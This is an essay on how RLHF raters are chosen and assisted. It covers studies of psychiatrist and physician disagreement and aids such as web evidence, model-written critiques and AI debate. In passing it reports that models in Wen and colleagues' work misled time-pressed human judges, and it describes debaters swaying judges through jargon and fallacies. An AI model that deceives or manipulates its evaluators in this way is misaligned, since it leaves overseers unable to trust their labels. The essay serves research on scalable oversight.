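In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence, or exercise authority over the system as representatives of the public. Evidence can concern either a fact or what a community believes, and the two kinds call for different raters.

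| View of the label | Whom to hire | If the designers disagree with a label | Coyne's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | They can overrule it | Should the model sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | They have a reason to change their minds | Is this medication dosage correct? |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | They have a reason to change their minds | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? |
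| Authority | A random, representative group | They comply anyway | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse? |

On the extension view, a specialist is worth hiring only if they reproduce the designers' judgments better than a cheaper rater. InstructGPT mostly worked this way, since OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, settled edge cases and favored candidates who agreed with them. The best argument for this view is that it keeps the company accountable. The company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to users, and it can't blame raters for the results if they only apply its standards. The strongest reply is that a few developers then make decisions for everyone else, which Coyne describes as a risk of elitism and paternalism. On hard tasks, the designers may also have no judgment to extend. An engineer who doesn't know the right dose of a drug can't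 tell raters which label to give. The engineer can ask them to find the right dose, but then the labels are evidence about the dose rather than an extension of the engineer's judgment.

The case for specialists is strongest on the evidence view. Whether a dose is toxic doesn't depend on what anyone believes, and a pharmacist usually knows more about it than the designers do. The strongest objection is that many questions put to specialists have no factual answer. Coyne rejects the evidence view for questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles them. Even when there is a fact, the people who know it may not have credentials. For example, members of a group can sometimes foresee harms to it that outsiders miss.

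On the authority view, expertise gives a rater no special claim, and no single rater has authority. A group gains authority when it represents the population, much like a small legislature, and the company agrees to accept its decisions. The best argument for this view is legitimacy, because people affected by a contested decision should have a say in it even if they don't choose best. The strongest objection is that the company hires the raters, writes the questions and can drop anyone it dislikes. Coyne answers that governments set up independent agencies and then stay out of their decisions. A company could do the same, but it would have to train on labels it considered mistaken. The view also can't cover the factual part of an answer, because a vote doesn't change whether a dose is toxic.

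Raters often don't know whether they are supposed to judge accuracy or state a preference. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026) asked 52 physicians to rank answers to patients' questions by how appropriately they answered, but also told them there was "no right or wrong order". The physicians preferred GPT-4's answer to a physician's in 78% of comparisons. Because of that instruction, the 78% figure reflects which answers they liked and can't establish which were accurate.

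A single preference label can also mix several roles. A rater choosing between two answers about antidepressants may be judging the dose, the tone and whether a chatbot should discuss the subject at all. Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for each of these, from different people where necessary. Someone still has to decide how much each counts in the final score. Coyne also warns companies against advertising one role while using another. If a company hires psychiatrists and drops those who disagree with its policy, the labels reflect the company's judgment, although the public may believe that independent experts decided.

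### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Mental health is a hard case for the evidence view because answering someone in distress involves both clinical facts and judgments about how a chatbot should behave. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 prompts from imaginary users. The prompts covered ten risks, such as supporting suicidal thoughts or going along with a delusion, and varied in severity and in how openly the user described the problem. Four models that newer ones have since replaced, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, answered every prompt.

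Three certified psychiatrists, with 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience, rated all 360 answers on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). They had practiced with the rubric together for 90 minutes, and they didn't know which model had written each answer.

The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers:

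ICC = V(answers) / (V(answers) + V(raters) + V(rest))

V stands for variance. V(answers) is how much the answers differ in the score a typical rater would give them. V(raters) is how much raters differ in overall strictness. V(rest) covers everything else, including one rater's reaction to one particular answer and carelessness. If these are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the ICC is 0.3. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and by a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor.

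| Factor | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha | Mean, psychiatrist A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
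| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Agreement was poor on every factor and worst on boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer explains the chatbot's limits and when to see a professional. Psychiatrists A and C differed on this factor by an average of 1.69 points.

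Jafari and colleagues emphasize that the psychiatrists disagreed most on suicide and self-harm. For answers about suicidal thoughts, ratings differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.598 points, compared with 0.461 for answers about ADHD. The difference is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale, and ratings of answers about hallucinations varied slightly more, at 0.602. Seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm, which is stronger support for the claim.

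In interviews after the rating, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and was lenient if it couldn't. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat. C stressed culture and circumstances. C gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer said outright that it came from an AI and not a professional, because a chatbot can't know how isolated users are or whom they could turn to. A was satisfied if the answer didn't pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help.

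Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three psychiatrists' disagreement is principled, and that neither more calibration nor more raters would resolve it. B told the researchers, "There's no blood test for a good response." They argue that averaging the scores produces a compromise that none of the psychiatrists holds.

### How well the evidence supports principled disagreement

The interviews make it plausible that the psychiatrists had different values, but the numbers are weaker evidence for this than they look.

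The negative alpha on boundaries doesn't mean the psychiatrists ranked the answers in opposite orders. Alpha compares how much raters differ on the same answer with how much two ratings picked at random from all the ratings would differ. Suppose one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2. They differ by two points every time, while two random ratings would match about half the time, so alpha is close to −1. But neither rater sees any difference between the answers, so they don't disagree about which is better. C came close to rating this way, giving a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. Jafari and colleagues also point out that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases.

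Differences in strictness matter less for preference labels than for scores. If C scored every answer one point lower than A, their ICC would fall, but they would still pick the same winner in every pair. The published results don't include a measure of agreement that ignores differences in strictness, so we can't tell from them how often the three raters would have chosen different winners.

The ICC for harm may be low partly because most of the answers were safe. If nearly all of them deserve a 4 or a 5, V(answers) is small, and even minor differences between raters produce a low ICC.

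The rubric may also have created some of the disagreement about boundaries. A score of 2 meant an answer had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans, while a 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role. An answer that had no disclaimer but didn't overstep fitted neither description. C may have given such an answer a 2 for the missing disclaimer, and A a 4 for the good advice. They did have different reasons for their readings, but the rubric could have asked two separate questions, one factual (does the answer say it comes from an AI?) and one about values (should it?). They would almost certainly have agreed on the factual one.

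One of the paper's arguments for a coherent outlook seems to rest on reading the harm scale backwards. Jafari and colleagues cite C's high harm scores when they write that C considered the answers less helpful and more harmful than the other raters did. But a 5 in their rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently rated the answers as safer than the others did.

The study also had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't separate the effect of an outlook from that of a personal habit. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so some differences may be noise. The interviews took place after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have been explaining their scores rather than recalling how they reached them. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be cautious about such explanations. They tried to make a small, now outdated language model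 imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals. When they gave the model an expert's stated criteria as well as the expert's background, the imitation got worse for seven of the nine and better for one. The model may have been too weak to use the criteria, but the experts may also have been unable to put their real standards into words.

The psychiatrists read each answer in isolation. B said in the interview that raters have to imagine who is receiving the advice, and that two raters may imagine different people. They could then give different scores even if they shared the same values.

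### Larger panels and fuller conversations

Agreement was also low among clinicians other than these three psychiatrists. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians rated single chatbot messages for concerning behavior, and their ICC was 0.31. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. These percentages aren't corrected for chance. They would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if half of the answers were desirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if 80% were.

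Jafari's team later polled over 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), the audience split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. An informal poll can't show why they disagreed, and the presenters may have picked contested examples. More raters would make the average more stable, though Jafari said in the article that it doesn't matter whether a developer has 3 experts or 1,000 if they disagree. By the standard formula, the average of three psychiatrists has a reliability of 0.22 on boundaries, and it would take about 32 of them to reach 0.75. But even a stable average can't settle whether the chatbot should include a disclaimer when some psychiatrists want one and others don't.

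Clinicians agreed much more in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), with an alpha of 0.77, even though the three psychiatrists had disagreed so much about suicide. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, up to 20 turns long, using a form with 30 specific items. Fuller context may have helped them agree, and so may the rubric, which specified in advance that failing to mention being an AI was a minor fault.

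This is weaker evidence against principled disagreement than it appears from the alpha. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the researchers' main employer, and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. In Coyne's terms, they may have been extending the judgment of the people who wrote the rubric. That helps a developer who wants consistent labels, but it doesn't establish that a missing disclaimer is a minor fault. Even with the form, the three clinicians were unanimous on only 75% of ratings. When two of them differed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

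### Physicians on questions of ethics

If differences in values cause much of the disagreement, physicians should also disagree when the question is openly about ethics. Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues (2024), in *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, gave 12 physicians 125 multiple-choice questions about ethical dilemmas. The physicians agreed with each other 55.9% of the time. For example, some would have kept a teenager's questions about sexual health confidential, while others argued for exceptions if someone was at risk.

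Three older language models, which had also written the questions, agreed with each other 76.8% of the time. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models might therefore serve as consultants on ethics. Agreement is a poor reason for this, since models often share errors. But the researchers also consider that several conflicting values can be equally valid. If so, a physician who rejects the majority answer hasn't made an error, and replacing one physician with another doesn't make a developer's labels more accurate.

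The physicians came from different specialties and countries, and none of the dilemmas involved a real patient. Part of the disagreement may again come from missing details, such as the teenager's age or what the law requires.

### 60,896 physician judgments

HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of graded medical conversations, is large enough to compare some of these explanations. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. For each judgment, a physician decided whether a model's answer met one of 34 written criteria. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

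The researchers then divided the variation in the yes-or-no labels into three parts:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Unexplained | 81.8% |

The 2.4% is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from some physicians being stricter overall than others, so a low value means the physicians were similarly strict. The paper also calls this figure an ICC, but the psychiatrists' ICC is the share of the variance that comes from differences between the answers.

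Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the unexplained 81.8% to physicians' reactions to particular cases and to random inconsistency. This overstates the disagreement, because their calculation has no separate term for the case. The unexplained part therefore also includes ordinary differences between answers, such as one answer that both physicians passed and another that both failed. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the disagreement itself. Two physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, and would have disagreed about 35% of the time by chance, given that 77% of the labels were passes. Chance-corrected agreement was therefore about 0.38, which means that around 60% of all the variation in labels comes from physicians judging the same case differently. Differences in how strict physicians are overall explain only about 4% of that disagreement.

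Missing information explained some of it. Through a separate process, physicians had classified some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Prompt | Cases in dispute | Odds of dispute, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | – |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing context or unclear wording more than doubled the odds of a dispute, while genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. The margin of error on the odds ratio for medical ambiguity runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so it could still modestly raise or lower the odds.

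Physicians who know that the evidence on a treatment is mixed can agree that an answer should say so, which may be why medical ambiguity didn't divide them. Criteria about expressing uncertainty had the lowest dispute rate (19.2%), and criteria about asking the user for more context had the highest (30.0%). Missing context is different because each physician has to guess what the patient left out. But the three categories explained only about 3.4% of the variation in whether a case was disputed, so most of the disagreement has no known cause.

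The researchers found no sign that physicians disagreed less on questions within their own specialty. But the test was weak, partly because the data didn't include the physicians' specialties. The researchers guessed them from the subjects of the questions each physician had judged, and on average a physician's most common subject made up only 42% of those questions. The test also measured agreement rather than accuracy, so a specialist who correctly noticed an error that a generalist missed would have increased disagreement. The data can't show whether a cardiologist judges answers about the heart more accurately than a dermatologist does.

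### Where the two studies conflict

The studies differ most clearly on how much individual raters matter. Psychiatrist A scored answers higher than Psychiatrist C did in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven HealthBench physicians with unusual grading patterns, but removing their judgments reduced the dispute rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

The type of question probably accounts for much of this. A five-point scale for empathy leaves more room for personal standards than a yes-or-no question about a specific criterion. With only three psychiatrists, one unusually strict rater also has a large effect. A developer who uses HealthBench-style criteria therefore has less reason to worry about raters' strictness than one who asks for general scores.

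The studies also point to different causes, and both may be right. Jafari and colleagues attribute disagreement to professional outlooks that more information would not reconcile, whereas the HealthBench results suggest that missing information causes at least some disputes. The HealthBench categories describe uncertainty about medicine, so they don't cover a dispute over whether a chatbot should always identify itself as an AI. Outlooks could also affect only some cases. A physician who puts safety first may be no stricter than colleagues overall, but may object to every answer that delays a referral. Such a pattern would barely show up in the 2.4%. When Borgohain and Mariathas let physicians differ in how they applied each criterion, the share attributed to the criteria themselves fell by half, which suggests that such patterns exist.

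Jafari and colleagues recommend having experts declare their outlook before they start and keeping the labels from each outlook separate. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend first filling the gaps in the prompts. A developer could test which helps more by giving the same experts the same answers with and without details about the user. If the details make the ratings more similar, the experts had been imagining different patients. If the ratings still differ as much, differences in outlook become a more likely explanation.

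Filling in missing details seems the better first step for most medical questions. It is simple, and the evidence for it comes from 186 physicians rather than three. For questions about a chatbot's proper role, more details about the user may not help, and separate labels make more sense.

### Testing whether a differing label is more accurate

When a specialist and a non-expert choose different answers, the specialist may have noticed an error (a higher k in the toy model) or may only have different priorities (different weights a and b). Four tests can help distinguish the two explanations.

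The most direct test checks the two raters' labels against an outside reference answer, using only the pairs on which they disagree, because the other pairs can't show which rater is better. Suppose they disagree on 100 pairs, and a test, a proof checker or a verified fact identifies the right answer for each. If the specialist is right on 80, their labels are clearly more accurate. If the specialist is right on 52, expertise made the labels different but not more accurate. Two equally good raters would produce a split of 60 to 40 or better in the specialist's favor about 3% of the time. The reference should come from outside the specialist's profession if possible, since a panel of colleagues may share the same preferences. Such a reference could show whether a crisis hotline number in a mental health answer works, but not whether the answer was warm enough.

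When a specialist and a non-expert disagree about which response is better, a second specialist can judge the same pairs without knowing about the disagreement. If the second specialist sides with the first only half the time, the first one's choices were probably noise or personal taste. If the two specialists nearly always agree, the difference between expert and non-expert labels is at least reproducible, but two people with the same training can share a mistake. Choosing a second specialist who trained elsewhere makes this less likely.

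A non-expert's disagreement with one specialist may also be weak evidence about the effect of expertise. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), human coders relabeled texts from three studies that had used experts. The coders disagreed with the experts no more than they disagreed with each other. Agreement between experts also fell from 93% to 60% on texts on which language models disagreed, which suggests that the same texts were hard for everyone.

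The first specialist should also judge some pairs again after a few weeks. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reviewed the same borderline breast biopsies twice repeated their own verdict only 53% of the time. When the business experts studied by Lin and colleagues rescored some proposals after about three months, 37.5% of the scores were unchanged and the rest had moved by one point. The paper doesn't give the number of scores, which could be as few as eight. If specialists can't repeat their own choices, their labels on those items don't reflect a stable outlook, let alone superior knowledge.

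The specialist can name an error in the rejected answer that other people can check. If the objection is that Actrapid is an insulin and not a painkiller, any physician will accept it, and a layperson can look it up. Someone who changes their choice for this reason had missed a fact. But if C points out that an answer never says it comes from an AI, A can agree and still prefer that answer, because the two psychiatrists weigh the omission differently.

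This test can fail if readers defer to a confident expert. Jafari and colleagues raise a similar concern about long calibration sessions, which may only teach experts to conform. A developer can reduce the risk by having each reader check objections independently, without knowing who made them, and by including some false ones. If readers accept the false objections too, their agreement with the real ones is weak evidence that the expert was right.

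Later outcomes sometimes show which expert was right. If one psychiatrist predicts that a cold answer will make people leave the chat and another predicts that it won't, a developer can compare how many people leave after each version. The comparison needs many users, because people may act for reasons unrelated to the chatbot and a single case therefore proves little. It would be unethical to test suicide risk this way by giving some users an answer that the developer believes to be dangerous. Experts' predictions can't replace such a test, because research cited by Jafari and colleagues found that clinical judgment predicted suicide only slightly better than chance.

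Measuring outcomes can also turn part of a dispute about values into a factual question. A trial of disclaimers might find that reminding people they are talking to an AI leads some to contact a doctor and others to stop talking altogether. Psychiatrists could help measure both effects and judge how serious they are. But patients may have as strong a claim as psychiatrists to be heard on how much harm to the second group is acceptable for the benefit of the first.

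## Helping non-experts judge: time, references and written critiques

A developer may not need a specialist even when the specialist's labels are clearly more accurate. The specialist may have caught an error by spending longer on the answer or knowing which reference work to open, and a non-expert could do the same with more time and better sources. A language model can also list possible errors for a non-expert to check, or two models can generate arguments for opposite answers. These aids won't help much if the specialist's advantage comes from knowledge that takes years to acquire.

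### Time and web access

More time is the simplest aid, and the judges whom Wen and colleagues' models misled had only minutes per answer. But more time helps little on some questions. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 multiple-choice questions in GPQA, a test Rein and colleagues released in 2023, so that outsiders could not answer them by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly, even with unrestricted web access and an average of over 30 minutes per question. People who held or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that the experts recognized as flawed in hindsight.

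Each question has four options, so guessing would get 25% of answers right on average. If people guess whenever they don't know, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists knew 53% to 65%.

Non-experts' 34% accuracy on GPQA doesn't show how often they would mislabel a pair of answers, because GPQA tested them on answering questions. A rater comparing two written answers has only one wrong choice to avoid, and the explanations may make an error easier or harder to spot. The gap between experts and non-experts is even harder to interpret on GPQA Diamond, a popular subset of 198 questions, because it includes only questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong.

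Web search helped more on specialist questions that were easier to research online. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. The researchers reworded existing questions so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the question into a search engine. Ten freelancers who spent about 20 minutes per question searching the web got 73% right. In another experiment by the same researchers, people answering similar questions from their own knowledge got 55%. The sample of freelancers was small, and their scores ranged from 50% to 90%. No specialists took the test, so it is unclear how much searching narrowed the gap between specialists and non-specialists.

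Another 106 freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, now an old model, before they did their research. The researchers told them that the answers were usually but not always correct. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so a participant who accepted every answer without research would have scored the same. After doing research, the participants scored 74%. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose during the research even when the answer was wrong, and a bonus of $15 per correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias. Participants may have found support for one claim in the answer and taken it as support for the conclusion.

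Half of these participants also got a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up. For a question about translating "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, the list included the exact meanings of two verbs. This group scored 73%, so the lists did not help. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Raters who give preference labels also read the answers before researching them, but they see two answers, which may protect them somewhat. In the earlier experiment, people who read arguments for both options before talking to a model were more accurate when the model was wrong, though not significantly more accurate overall.

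### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which kinds of information help a non-expert most. They had crowdworkers check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, and used the judgments of other, more careful human raters as the reference answers. Individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time.

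On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of crowdworkers was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The researchers showed new groups of crowdworkers different parts of the AI's work on these sentences. Accuracy rose significantly, from about 69% to 73%, only when a group saw search results and verbatim quotations from web pages without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

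When the AI's verdict was right, crowdworkers who saw the quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for those without help. When the verdict was wrong, the quotations did not lower accuracy (64.0% with them, 61.5% without help). Crowdworkers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but they did worse than those without help when it was wrong.

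Accuracy was 91.3%, higher than the AI's alone, when the AI's verdicts were used for the cases where it was confident and a majority vote of crowdworkers with quotations was used for the other 280 cases. Non-experts can therefore improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are, if the developer knows where the AI is weak and doesn't show them its conclusions.

In a later round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Crowdworkers from the same pool scored 82.7% without help, up from 75.1%, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. They had probably learned through practice how to find evidence themselves, although weaker raters may also have dropped out. Crowdworkers seem able to learn some of a specialist fact-checker's skills on the job.

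### Critiques written by a model

Quotations help raters check published facts, but they can't show where an argument or a program goes wrong. For that, a developer can use critique assistance, in which a model reads a prompt and an answer and lists possible faults, usually quoting the part of the answer that each one concerns. The rater checks each fault and discards any that are false or trivial. The rater then scores the answer, or repeats the process with a second answer and chooses between them.

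As with critiques of proofs, the method relies on errors being easier to check than to find. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that should open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether a file's address started with that name. CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write critiques, wrote that a user could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name. A rater who has never programmed can see that "/safedir2" also starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT also warned about symlinks, which are entries in one folder that lead to a file somewhere else. A rater has to know how symlinks work to judge that warning.

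OpenAI first tested the approach on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), labelers listed faults in short summaries of longer texts, with or without eight critiques written by a model. They found about 50% more faults with the critiques and took only slightly longer.

The labelers might have accepted bad critiques, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The people who had written the flawed summaries judged 71% of the faults found with help to be valid, and 73% of those found without it. The number of valid faults per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help. These figures imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

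Labelers could check any of these critiques against the text, so the model saved them attention rather than supplying knowledge they lacked. Their task was also to list faults, not to choose between answers. Saunders and colleagues had first tried a comparison task but found it harder to work with.

McAleese and colleagues studied code review, using contractors who had relevant training and a median of five years' experience in Python. The contractors typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing a program. One test used subtle bugs that contractors had planted in programs written by ChatGPT. Another used natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a rater had already noticed.

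CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. On programs with natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, even though people had already found those bugs. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. The reviewers also sometimes didn't know a particular Python library, and some of the planted bugs were very hard to find.

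The models also invented bugs and raised trivial objections far more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also made more false claims. Some reviewers started from CriticGPT's draft and could delete, edit or add comments. On programs with natural bugs, their critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and much more complete than those of reviewers working alone. The assisted critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial objections than CriticGPT's, but more than the unaided reviewers'.

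McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless, most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of cases found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave such low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had objected to. Some second raters may also have accepted a false objection. Still, many ordinary labels probably miss errors that a rater would recognize if someone pointed them out.

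### Debate

A rater who reads a single critique sees no reply to it. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and attack each other's claims before a judge decides. Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018, assuming that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* with human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. The questions came from QuALITY, which Wen and colleagues also used, but these judges never saw the story and read only the arguments and short quotations that software had verified. In the comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask questions.

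Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, with language models as debaters. They trained 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their decisions.

| Debaters or adviser | Judge's accuracy with one adviser | Judge's accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|
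| People (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 78% | 88% |

Judges in Khan and colleagues' study who saw only the question and the two options scored 60%.

Debate made no significant difference with GPT-4 in the earlier study, partly because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. When it did so as a single adviser, judges still chose the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 60% for human advisers. In about half of the mistakes with human advisers, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply that evidence. Khan and colleagues also found, using AI judges, that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

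These judges lacked only the text and could understand any quotation from it once they saw it, unlike a layperson reading about organic chemistry. The verified quotations also mattered because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could otherwise make up a different story. Few hard tasks come with a source that settles the question so clearly.

An adviser who is wrong half the time is also a weak baseline for debate. A real model usually argues for its own best answer, so trusting it works fairly well. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method outperformed a modern model that argued for its own best answer.

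### Later tests of debate

Later experiments asked about real topics, on which judges may already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. They were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, whether or not they accepted the scientific consensus, but those who accepted it benefited more.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger debater than the earlier models. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. When judges had a single adviser instead, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

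The rise is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is low. The judges started below 50% because many of them held false beliefs about the subject, so a debate that only left them unsure would have brought them most of the way to 50%. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates in this condition, and with so few, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Majority votes by small groups of judges reached 62.5%, and discussing the debate as a group didn't raise accuracy further.

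Other tests of debate found no consistent benefit. Jain and colleagues tried a one-round debate on their 280 difficult sentences, with one AI argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". Accuracy did not improve and was significantly lower than with quotations alone. Carro and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks. In their own experiments, debate helped some AI judges and made others less accurate.

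Debaters can also win votes through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote debates about detective stories and then revised one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated emphasis on an early point. The instructions did not allow either side to invent facts. Across 369 judges, the revisions moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the revised side (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was accusing the true culprit. The effect may be larger than in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only revisions that had swayed at least one AI judge. Still, the judges were swayed by the same cues that mislead raters reading a single answer, even though an opponent could reply.

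### When the rater cannot check the critic

A critique or a debate gives a non-expert something to check, but the non-expert may not be able to check it. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers, always citing a real fault, and to 30% of right answers, always citing an invented one. A rater who accepts an objection rejects the answer. The table shows the results for three raters who each see equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

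| Rater | Real objections accepted | False objections accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Share of rejected answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes every objection | 100% | 100% | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Accepts objections at random | 50% | 50% | 40% | 15% | 73% |
| Can check most objections | 90% | 20% | 72% | 6% | 92% |

The first two raters add nothing to the critic's judgment, because they trust a fluent objection just as they used to trust a fluent answer. Only the third makes the labels more reliable than the critic's own verdicts, and doing so requires some knowledge of the subject or a source that settles the point.

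An experiment like this can succeed even if participants can't recognize the model's mistakes. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found that on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Many participants may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, which works as long as people know things that the model doesn't.

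A false critique can also cause shared errors, because raters who can't check it may all reject the same correct answer. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could introduce consistent biases of this kind, which might make the trained model worse. They did not test this by training a model on critique-assisted labels.

On a question like those in GPQA, a critic's objection may rest on a claim about a reaction mechanism that only a chemist can judge. If non-expert raters can't evaluate that claim, the developer could use the critic's verdicts directly and not pay for raters, but would still need a chemist to find out how often the critic is wrong.

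## What expert labels cost and when they are worth it

The price of an expert label depends on hourly pay, the time each item takes and the margin of the company that supplies the rater.

### Hourly pay in late 2026

On December 5, 2026, advertised pay for AI training jobs typically ranged from $35 to $150 an hour, with a median of $50, across 3,262 rates from 49 platforms (AITraining.jobs, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). These jobs include transcription and writing as well as judging answers. The platform micro1 offered $40 to $70 for a "Prompt & Response Evaluator", which is probably close to preference labeling (listed in AITraining.jobs, *Technical Interviewer, AI Expert at Weekday, $50–$60/hr*).

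Pay for specialists varies widely, even within one field. The table, drawn from AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, shows the highest and lowest median rates that individual platforms advertised between November 7 and December 4, 2026.

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
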